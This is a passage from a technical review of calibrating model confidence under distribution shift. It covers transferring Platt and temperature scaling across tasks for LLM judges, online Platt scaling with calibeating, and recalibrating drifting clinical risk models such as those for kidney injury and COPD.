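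Isotonic regression reduced Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard and from 0.166 to 0.056 on GSM8K when it used all the available labels, between 700 and 7,473 depending on the dataset. Confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in the final answer.

### When labels from another task are enough

Ma and colleagues also applied each correction to the other dataset without refitting. The isotonic curve fitted on GSM8K lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413, but the curve fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355 because it lowered confidence far too much.

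A rough calculation explains the asymmetry. If a correction lowers every confidence by a and the correct reduction on the target task is b, the remaining error is |a − b|. This is smaller than the original error b only if a is less than 2b. So a correction for overconfidence helps on a new task if the model was less than about twice as overconfident on the old task as on the new one. Llama was almost four times as overconfident on GSMHard as on GSM8K.

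Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had more success with transfer in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. Their method applies Platt scaling to a model's confidence, then rewrites the answer to match the corrected value, using phrases such as "probably". They tested it on five open models of 7 to 31 billion parameters, fitting the Platt curve on 30% of one dataset and applying it to two others. Three of these models also rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded.

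When confidence was measured by agreement among 20 sampled answers, curves fitted on other datasets lowered calibration error by 31% to 57% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Curves fitted on the same dataset lowered it by 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. Errors also fell on MMLU, but those results are hard to compare because the reported absolute and percentage reductions imply different starting errors for different source datasets.

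Yeh and colleagues note that the models were overconfident on all three datasets. Average confidence was too high by 0.18 on MMLU and by 0.33 on each of the other two, so no source was twice as overconfident as its target. This similarity is probably why their Platt curves transferred better than those in the audit, where some source tasks had very high or very low accuracy.

A transferred temperature can also do much more damage to token probabilities than to a judge's score. Too high a temperature pushes a judge's score towards 0.5, because the score has only two outcomes, but it can push a token's probability almost to zero, because the token shares probability with every other token in the vocabulary. This seems to have happened when Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's GSM8K temperature, 3.90, to Llama, whose own temperature was 1.82. Llama's ECE rose to 0.824, exactly equal to its accuracy,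 so its average confidence must have been close to zero.

### Why weighting changed nothing

In the audit, importance-weighted Platt scaling gave almost the same results as ordinary Platt scaling. To check whether a bug in their code was the cause, Afrin and Shihab simulated shifts using the real judge scores, so they would know the correct weights. In the strong covariate shift, they made 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones correct, then drew mostly high scores for the source and mostly low scores for the target. The table shows the average Brier score on the target.

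| Simulated shift | Ordinary Platt | Estimated weights | Correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

Weighting therefore works when its assumptions hold and the shift is large enough to matter. For label shift, the EM correction (middle column) achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

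On the real tasks, Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights from the words in the questions. In at least half of the transfers, the classifier could separate source from target perfectly, since a programming problem shares little wording with a yes-or-no question. Every source question then looked about equally unlike the target, so after clipping and rescaling, all the weights were close to 1. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24 because source and target had almost nothing in common, whereas such a high value in the section on image domain adaptation would have meant that the two domains were indistinguishable. The weighting identity therefore does not apply here. Afrin and Shihab limit this conclusion to the words of the questions, because another representation might show more overlap.

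They also conclude that the real shifts are not label shift, because the EM correction increased the average Brier score. That is plausible for a change of task, but the test is weak because EM started from the unreliable source-fitted Platt curves and had only 16 unlabeled target scores to estimate the new share of correct answers.

### Other answers and stronger judges

Repeating the main experiment with Llama-3.2-1B's answers changed little. The target temperature lowered the Brier score by 0.155 with a harm rate of 0.05, compared with 0.143 and 0.08 for the source temperature. The EM correction was again the only method that did harm on average. Rewording the judges' instructions did not change the main conclusions either, although the share of replies without a usable score ranged from 2% to 11%.

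Stronger judges start with better scores, so a bad correction can do more harm. The four newer open judges, with seven to nine billion parameters, had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Source-fitted Platt scaling increased it by 0.018 on average and made 55% of the transfers worse. Platt scaling on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118, to about 0.18, which is clearly better than always predicting 0.5.

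Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Its raw score was 0.232, and Platt scaling raised it by 0.052 when fitted on the source and lowered it by 0.052 when fitted on the target. The target-fitted version never made the score worse, but one judge provides only eight distinct test sets. Newer Claude models have since replaced Sonnet 4.5, and these results don't show whether a temperature fitted on the source would still work on stronger judges.

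The audit is a preprint. Its answers come from two very small models, and a strong model would make fewer and subtler mistakes. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For summarization, a small language model supplied the correctness labels for 65% of the answers, and a strict word-overlap rule agreed with the final labels only 32.5% of the time.

### Predicting which transfers will fail

Comparing the share of correct answers on the two tasks was not a reliable way to recognize a harmful transfer. In the main experiment, this accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score from source-fitted Platt scaling, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the other model's answers, the correlation was 0.09. Measuring the gap with the same labels as the outcome would have inflated the first correlation to 0.44.

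Afrin and Shihab give an example of why we can learn so little from the accuracy gap. Half of the answers have a score of 0.25 and half have 0.75, and on the source each score equals the fraction of answers with that score that are correct. This is still true on one target, but on another, 75% of the answers scored 0.25 are correct and only 25% of those scored 0.75. Half of all answers are correct on the source and on both targets, so the accuracy gap is zero for both targets, but the calibration error is zero on the first and 0.5 on the second.

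The raw Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better guide. Accounting for other factors, an increase of 0.1 in that score went with an increase of about 0.027 after correction. The result was similar with the other model's answers.

The audit also includes a certificate, a statistical test that rejects a correction only if its calibration error on the target must be above a chosen limit. It takes the accuracy gap and subtracts the change in the average corrected score and the correction's average error on the source. It then subtracts 6ε for sampling error, where, with n labels from each task,

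ε = √(ln(4(K + 1) / δ) / (2n)).

K is the number of corrections under test and δ is the allowed chance of a mistake. With K = 6, δ = 0.05 and n = 16 labels, ε is 0.44 and 6ε is 2.7. An accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, so the certificate can never reject anything with 16 labels. With 1,024 labels, 6ε is still 0.33. In simulations with a limit of 0.10, the certificate produced no false claims but detected only 13% of the failures.

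Part of this weakness comes from how Afrin and Shihab built the certificate. They prove that the calibration error on the target is at least the gap between accuracy and average corrected confidence there. Checking this gap directly would be a better test because it needs no source data and an allowance of only 2ε, or 0.11 with 1,024 labels, but it still wouldn't be useful with 16 labels. Afrin and Shihab sensibly recommend using a small number of labels to fit a target temperature instead.

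### Better probabilities and worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also simulated a system that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a penalty of 0.5. They fitted one Platt curve on all the tasks except the target. The curve moved many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

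A correction can improve the Brier score but lead to worse decisions, because each decision depends only on which side of the threshold the judge's probability falls. Suppose 60% of the target answers are correct and the judge gives each answer a 0.95 probability of being correct. A correction from harder tasks lowers this to 0.45. The Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.26 because 0.45 is closer to 0.60 than 0.95 is. But the system now abstains on every answer instead of accepting it, which raises the average loss from 0.40 to 0.50 if accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.50.

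The size of the increase in the audit is hard to interpret. If the loss is 1 for a wrongly accepted answer, 0 for a correct one and 0.5 for an abstention, accepting 37% of the answers and abstaining on the rest gives an average loss of at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685. The reported 0.728 is higher, so the calculation must have used a larger loss for mistakes or a different formula.

Temperature scaling would have left these decisions unchanged, because it never moves a score across 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, it could have stopped the system from accepting anything. If a deployer applies a strictly increasing correction to both the scores and the threshold, the system accepts the same answers as before. Recalibration therefore improves decisions only when it shows that the old threshold was wrong.

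The right threshold also depends on the target. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) tests a probe that uses a video model's internal activity to predict whether the video so far contains enough evidence to answer a question. On a new set of videos, the probe still ranked moments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on those videos. But with its old threshold, it classified 99.3% of the moments as having enough evidence and was right only 13.8% of the time. After only the threshold was refitted on eight labeled videos, the probe was right 86.5% of the time.

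Always answering "not enough evidence" would have been right about 86% of the time, so the repair is less dramatic than it looks. The eight videos mostly provided information about how rare the other answer was. Even with the best possible threshold, the probe would have beaten a constant answer by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Larger judges also need thresholds that suit their scores. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, without recalibration, on students' science answers. Across two confidence measures, 86% of the scores were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept almost every grade. The best calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average ECE of 0.100 when it reported its own confidence. By the earlier calculation, recalibrating with 16 labels might not reduce that error.

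Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also measured the share of grades a school could automate while keeping 90% of the automated grades correct. Based on the four largest models' self-reported confidence, this share averaged 4% on long chemistry answers, and 17% and 31% on two sets of short answers. A strictly increasing correction to the confidence scores would not raise these shares, because it would not change how the grades rank by confidence.

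## Recalibrating a system while it is in use

A correction fitted on one batch of labels goes out of date if the data keep changing. If outcomes become known while the system is in use, as when a hospital learns whether a patient's kidneys failed, the deployer can use them as labels to adjust the correction before the next prediction. Because these labels come from the target data, the deployer doesn't need to assume covariate shift or label shift.

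### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, leave the trained model alone and adjust the slope a and intercept b of its Platt curve after every outcome. For each new input, their method takes five steps:

1. Take the model's score f and predict p = σ(a × logit(f) + b).
2. Observe the outcome y, which is 1 or 0.
3. Compute the gradient of the log loss, g = (p − y) × (logit(f), 1).
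4. Add ggᵀ to a 2 × 2 matrix A, which starts as 100 times the identity matrix.
5. Replace (a, b) with (a, b) − 10 × A⁻¹g.

The pair (a, b) starts at (1, 0), which leaves scores unchanged. If its length ever exceeds 100, a further step pulls it back.

Suppose the first score is 0.9 and the outcome is 0. The gradient is 0.9 × (2.20, 1) = (1.98, 0.90), and the rule moves (a, b) to (0.81, −0.09). The next input scored 0.9 gets a probability of 0.845. If the outcome had been 1, the probability would have risen only to 0.905, because the prediction was nearly right.

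The matrix A grows with every label, so the steps get smaller, but the factor of 10 keeps them from shrinking too fast. Refitting the curve on all past labels after each outcome would move it by roughly A⁻¹g, so the online rule moves it about ten times as far. In a long, stable stream, these larger steps put about two thirds of the weight on the most recent tenth of the labels.

### What the regret bound promises

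The guarantee for this method concerns its regret, which is its total log loss minus that of the best single Platt curve, chosen with hindsight. If all scores are between 0.01 and 0.99, Gupta and Ramdas prove that the regret after T predictions is at most

2(e^B + 10B) × ln T + 1,

where B is the largest length of (a, b) allowed for the best curve. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs and outcomes, so it covers every kind of shift. With B = 2, it allows an average excess log loss of 0.09 per prediction after 5,000 predictions and 0.006 after 100,000. The first figure is large, since always predicting 0.5 has a log loss of only 0.69. The proof also sets the step size according to B, while the experiments used the fixed values above.

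Low regret does not guarantee good calibration, because the best fixed curve may itself be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives every answer the same score and is right 90% of the time in the first half of a stream and 70% in the second. The best fixed confidence is 0.80, so a method that always gave 0.80 would have no regret but would be off by 0.10 throughout.

Even without shift, a Platt curve may not fit the true relation between score and outcome. If an opponent could see each predicted probability p and set the outcome to 1 when p is 0.5 or less and to 0 otherwise, any deterministic method would be badly miscalibrated.

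### Calibeating

One way to correct what the Platt curve misses is to compare earlier predictions with what happened. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, start by splitting a forecaster's Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = refinement score + calibration score.

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast. The refinement score is the variance of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast, and it is low if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

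With hindsight, a forecaster can remove the calibration score by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on all the days that had that forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, each 70% becomes 40%. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do almost as well without hindsight by using only the earlier days with the same forecast. They call this calibeating because it beats the original Brier score by the calibration score.

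The proof compares two sums for each group of days with the same forecast. Let m be the average of the first n − 1 outcomes in the group. When outcome n arrives, the corrected forecast m has a squared error of (y − m)². The sum of squared distances from the group's own average rises by (1 − 1/n)(y − m)², so the corrected forecast loses at most 1/n more. Over the whole group, the extra loss is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. With K different forecasts and t days, the corrected Brier score therefore exceeds the original refinement score by at most

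K(ln t + 1) / t.

The bound requires no assumption about the weather, which may change at any time or even depend on earlier forecasts. With ten different forecasts, the bound is 0.079 after 1,000 days and 0.010 after 10,000. If every original forecast was off by 0.10, the calibration score was 0.01, so the bound guarantees an improvement only after about 10,000 days.

Calibeating has the same weakness under drift as the regret bound, because it is measured against the best fixed value for each forecast. If an event occurs in 90% of the first 1,000 cases and 70% of the next 500, the running average is 83%.

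Gupta and Ramdas combine online Platt scaling, which follows the drift, with calibeating, which then corrects the Platt predictions in ten bins. If the Platt curve gives 0.75, and the event happened 85% of the time when earlier predictions were between 0.7 and 0.8, the combined method predicts 0.85.

Another version chooses at random between neighboring values. This protects it against an opponent who knows the probability of each choice but not which value the method picks. For bins of width ε, its expected calibration error after T predictions is at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√T). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.33 after 5,000 predictions and 0.07 after a million.

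A method can achieve calibration through random choice, without a model or any inputs, but its predictions may be useless. On hourly rain records from Pittsburgh, one such method soon predicted 0.35 every time, close to the overall frequency of 0.37. The combined methods are informative because they use the model's scores.

### Tests on drifting data

Gupta and Ramdas first simulated three streams of 6,000 points, one for each basic kind of shift. They trained a logistic regression on the first 1,000 points and recalibrated it online on the rest.

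- For covariate shift, the inputs moved gradually through regions where the chance of a positive outcome alternated between 10% and 90%.
- For label shift, the share of positive outcomes fell from 95% to 5%.
- For conditional shift, the inputs kept the same distribution, but chances of 10% and 90% both moved to around 50%.

Online Platt scaling improved both accuracy and calibration in all three streams, without information about the type of shift. Late in the covariate-shift stream, the original model's predictions were the reverse of the truth, and the fitted slope became negative and reversed them, which temperature scaling cannot do. Midway through the stream, however, the predictions were only loosely related to the outcomes, and Platt scaling could only lower their confidence.

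The researchers also used four public datasets on bank marketing, credit default, customer churn and fetal health. They created drift by sorting the records, for example by customers' age in the marketing data. For the three larger datasets, they trained a random forest on the first 1,000 records and fitted an ordinary Platt curve on the next 1,000. They compared the online methods with this fixed curve and with one refitted every 500 records. They call the refitted curve "windowed", but each refit uses all labels so far, not just recent ones.

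In plots of calibration error over time, online Platt scaling had a lower error than the raw model, the fixed curve and the refitted curve on all four datasets. Adding calibeating gave the lowest error throughout, and reduced a measure of how well the predictions separate the outcomes by only about 0.005.

The refitted curve was almost as good as online Platt scaling on the real datasets, so frequent refitting may be enough when drift is mild. It did much worse on additional simulated streams with stronger drift, probably because it gives old labels as much weight as new ones. When the researchers shuffled the real records to remove the drift, the differences between methods shrank, but calibeating still had the lowest error.

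### Short and long windows

Refitting only on recent labels would keep older ones from affecting the curve, but the deployer has to choose how many labels to keep. Suppose a model gives every answer the same score, and its accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.7 after 1,000 answers. The corrected score is the share of correct answers among the latest 50, the latest 500 or all of them. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for each choice, including error from both outdated labels and sampling noise.

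| Answers since the drop | Latest 50 | Latest 500 | All past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.181 | 0.191 |
| 250 | 0.065 | 0.101 | 0.160 |
| 500 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.134 |
| 2,000 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.067 |

The short window adjusts fully to the drop after 50 answers, but its estimates stay noisy. The long window becomes more accurate after about 345 answers, though its total squared error since the drop remains higher until about 1,600 answers. The short window is therefore the better choice only if drops of this size occur more than once every 1,600 answers or so.

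A deployer can also keep a long window and discard the old labels when there are signs of a change. One possible rule is to discard them if 12 or more of the latest 50 answers are wrong. If accuracy is still 0.9, a block of 50 answers has a 0.3% chance of triggering a false alarm. If accuracy has fallen to 0.7, the chance of detecting the fall is 86%. A fall to 0.85 would usually go unnoticed, but would also do less harm.

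*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* combines a moving window with an alarm, using models that predict whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will survive for 28 days. The study checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved this window forward by 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 0.03. Every updating method tried on the main model lowered this gap by about 0.10 compared with no updating. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing the slope too.

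### Calibration drift in hospitals

COVID-19 was an unusually fast change, but hospital models also drift in ordinary years. Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict whether patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years.

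According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the models' AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed this. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, patients became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

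The same article describes a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%.

Predicted risk rose, but mortality fell. A change in the mix of patients alone should have raised both, so patients with the same recorded characteristics must have become less likely to die, which is conditional shift. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* attributes the drift to rapid improvements in outcomes. A method that used only unlabeled patient records could have detected that patients were sicker, but not that surgery had improved.

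Calibration may drift less in more flexible models. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis's thesis on kidney injury and on death within 30 days of admission, random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions, possibly because they capture interactions between patient characteristics and so are less sensitive to a new mix of patients.

Drift doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but an analysis of decisions based on the models found no loss of clinical usefulness. This may be because few of the errors moved a probability across a decision threshold.

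It is hard to know how typical these cases are. The systematic review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review, which found that studies of such models seldom reported calibration. The newer review concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than a complex architecture when a model is used in a new hospital.

### Recalibrating or refitting

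Once a hospital detects drift, it can recalibrate the old model's probabilities or refit the model. Refitting can correct more kinds of error but requires estimating more parameters. Fitting d parameters to n labels raises the expected log loss by roughly d/(2n). With 1,000 patients, the increase is 0.001 for recalibrating with a slope and intercept and 0.018 for refitting a regression with 36 predictors. Refitting is therefore worthwhile only if the additional errors it corrects account for at least 0.017 of log loss.

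*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a statistical test for choosing how to update a model. The test compares the available updates, including recalibration and full refitting, and accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited number of recent patients. It is designed to recommend the simplest update that performs about as well as the more complex ones. The test needs only predictions and outcomes, so it works for random forests and neural networks as well as regressions.

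Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, compared updating by this test with refitting every year and with never updating. Updating by the test mostly meant recalibrating occasionally, and it gave better-calibrated predictions. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later study in which the same group followed, for six years, a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Monitoring led to one refit and two recalibrations, and gave better calibration than either the original model, which overestimated the risk, or a model retrained every year.

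As new labels arrive, a system can also use each batch either to train the model or to calibrate it. In *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning*, Nikolaou, Mellor and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to choose between the two for each batch, based on how much each had improved the predictions so far. This gave better probabilities than calibrating at fixed intervals.

### Bayesian updating with a limit on harm

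Frequent updates can make predictions worse, especially when they use data from few patients. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that limits this harm in advance. It starts with a probability distribution over the slope and intercept, centered on the original correction. The method updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each outcome and averages over it to make each prediction. A narrow starting distribution keeps a handful of unusual patients from changing the predictions much.

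The method has two versions. Bayesian logistic revision, or BLR, assumes that one curve is right for the whole period, so old outcomes count as much as new ones. MarBLR assumes that the right curve can change at any step with a small probability α, so it gives more weight to recent outcomes.

Feng and colleagues measure two kinds of regret. Type I regret is the average increase in log loss compared with leaving the original model alone, and Type II regret is the average excess over the best sequence of corrections in hindsight. For BLR, the bound on Type I regret shrinks in proportion to

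(d / T) × ln(1 + T/d),

where d is the number of parameters and T the number of patients. The bound for MarBLR has an extra term that grows with α and does not shrink to zero over time. In return, MarBLR can follow a moving target more closely, which lowers its Type II regret.

These bounds hold for any sequence of data, as does the bound for online Platt scaling. They are more useful to a hospital because they compare against the unchanged model, and the hospital can cap the possible harm by choosing the starting distribution. In the recalibration tests, the researchers capped this harm at 5% of the original model's initial log loss.

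They tested the method on 108,002 admissions to the hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, from 2012 to 2020. The task was to predict a diagnosis of COPD, a chronic lung disease. They trained boosted trees on the first 2,500 admissions, recalibrated them on the next 1,000 and then updated the correction after every ten admissions. ECI in the table is the estimated calibration index, which measures miscalibration and is zero when calibration is perfect.

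| Method | ECI | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 1.526 | 0.099 | 0.904 |
| Recalibrated with BLR | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.906 |
| Recalibrated with MarBLR | 0.450 | 0.079 | 0.907 |
| Trees refitted on all past data | 0.657 | 0.078 | 0.924 |
| Original and refitted trees, combined by BLR | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.924 |

BLR removed 55% of the miscalibration and MarBLR removed 71%. Much of the drift was probably a fall in the frequency of COPD, which was the diagnosis in 5.2% of the admissions used for the first recalibration but only about 2.5% of later ones. Always predicting 2.5% would give a log loss of about 0.117, so recalibrating with MarBLR roughly doubled the original model's advantage over a constant prediction.

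Refitting the trees improved the ranking far more than recalibration could, but the refitted trees were less well calibrated than the original trees recalibrated with MarBLR. Combining old and new trees gave both the better ranking and the better calibration.

Feng and colleagues conclude that BLR is good enough in most settings, because the two versions usually performed about equally well. But for plain recalibration of the COPD model, miscalibration was about a third lower with MarBLR than with BLR, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. MarBLR, which discounts older data, seems the safer choice when a hospital expects continuing drift and does not refit its model.

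The cap on harm applies only to the average over all patients and the whole period. In simulations with 500 patients, calibration briefly worsened at the start, before enough labels had arrived. A particular group of patients can also end up worse off.

The simulations included two groups, which made up 20% and 80% of patients. MarBLR lowered the overall ECI from 0.910 to 0.301 when it ignored the groups, and to 0.241 when it could correct them differently. The separate correction lowered the smaller group's ECI from 0.590 to 0.498 but raised the larger group's from 0.176 to 0.233, and overall log loss hardly changed.

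### Late and missing labels

None of these experiments used a language model. The same updates would work on a language model's confidence, because they need only a score and an outcome. But it is often harder to find out whether an answer was right than whether a patient fell ill, since users may never check the answer or report back. If the provider replaces the model, the old labels describe the previous model's answers, so the deployer should restart the correction.

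Labels may arrive too late even when all of them eventually arrive. For a model that predicts 28-day survival, each label takes four weeks. Suppose each label in the earlier example arrives 500 answers late. The confidence is then 0.20 too high on all 500 answers before the first new label, for a total squared error of 20. Catching up afterwards adds only about 0.7 with the short window and 6.7 with the long one, so the delay matters more than the choice of window.

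Using labels as soon as they arrive can also bias the correction. A death within 28 days is known at once, but survival is known only on day 28. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die within 28 days, five of them in the first week. After a week, all five known outcomes are deaths. The correction should therefore use only patients admitted at least 28 days ago, including those who died early. Feng and colleagues also suggest waiting for doctors to correct missed diagnoses, which makes the labels more accurate but the correction slower.

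Some cases never get labels because nobody checks them. Suppose a company sends a model's answers to a human reviewer only when the model's confidence is below 0.9. If accuracy on the other answers falls from 95% to 70%, the company will have no labels with which to detect the drop. A Platt curve fitted on the reviewed answers still assigns probabilities to the rest, but it extrapolates from confidences below 0.9.

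Letting reviewers choose which cases to check creates a different bias. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and reviewers, who often notice signs of an error, check half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. They label 100 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so the measured accuracy is 44%, while the true accuracy is 80%. An online method that used these labels without correction would set the model's confidence far too low, and collecting more labels the same way would not help.

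The remedy is to review a random sample of all answers, including the confident ones. If reviewers check every answer with confidence below 0.9 and a random 5% of the others, each label from the second group should get a weight of 20. This is importance weighting with known weights, so they don't have to be estimated, but the weighting still reduces the effective sample size. If the company accepts 1,000 answers a day, the sample provides 50 labels, and at an accuracy of 70% the daily estimate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

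### When a prediction changes the outcome

Hospital predictions are meant to change patients' outcomes. Suppose certain patients have a 40% risk of kidney injury without treatment and 20% with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The model correctly predicts a 40% risk without treatment, the doctors treat these patients, and only 20% develop kidney injury. The prediction now looks like an overestimate, so an online correction lowers it. Once it drops below 30%, the doctors stop treating these patients, the injury rate returns to 40%, and the prediction rises again.

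If the correction moves in small steps, the prediction settles near 30%. Doctors then treat about half of the patients, and about 30% of all patients fall ill. The predictions are calibrated, but a patient's treatment depends only on whether the last few outcomes moved the correction up or down.

The guarantees for online Platt scaling, calibeating and BLR still hold here because they allow any sequence of outcomes. But they concern the outcomes that occurred, while the doctors need to know the risk without treatment. Feng and colleagues suggest a different target, the outcome that would have occurred if the doctor had not seen the prediction. This still differs from the risk without treatment, because doctors may treat some patients anyway. A hospital could estimate Feng and colleagues' target by withholding the prediction for a random subset of patients, or by applying causal inference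 to existing records. Withholding predictions may leave some patients without treatment they need, and causal inference requires the records to contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.
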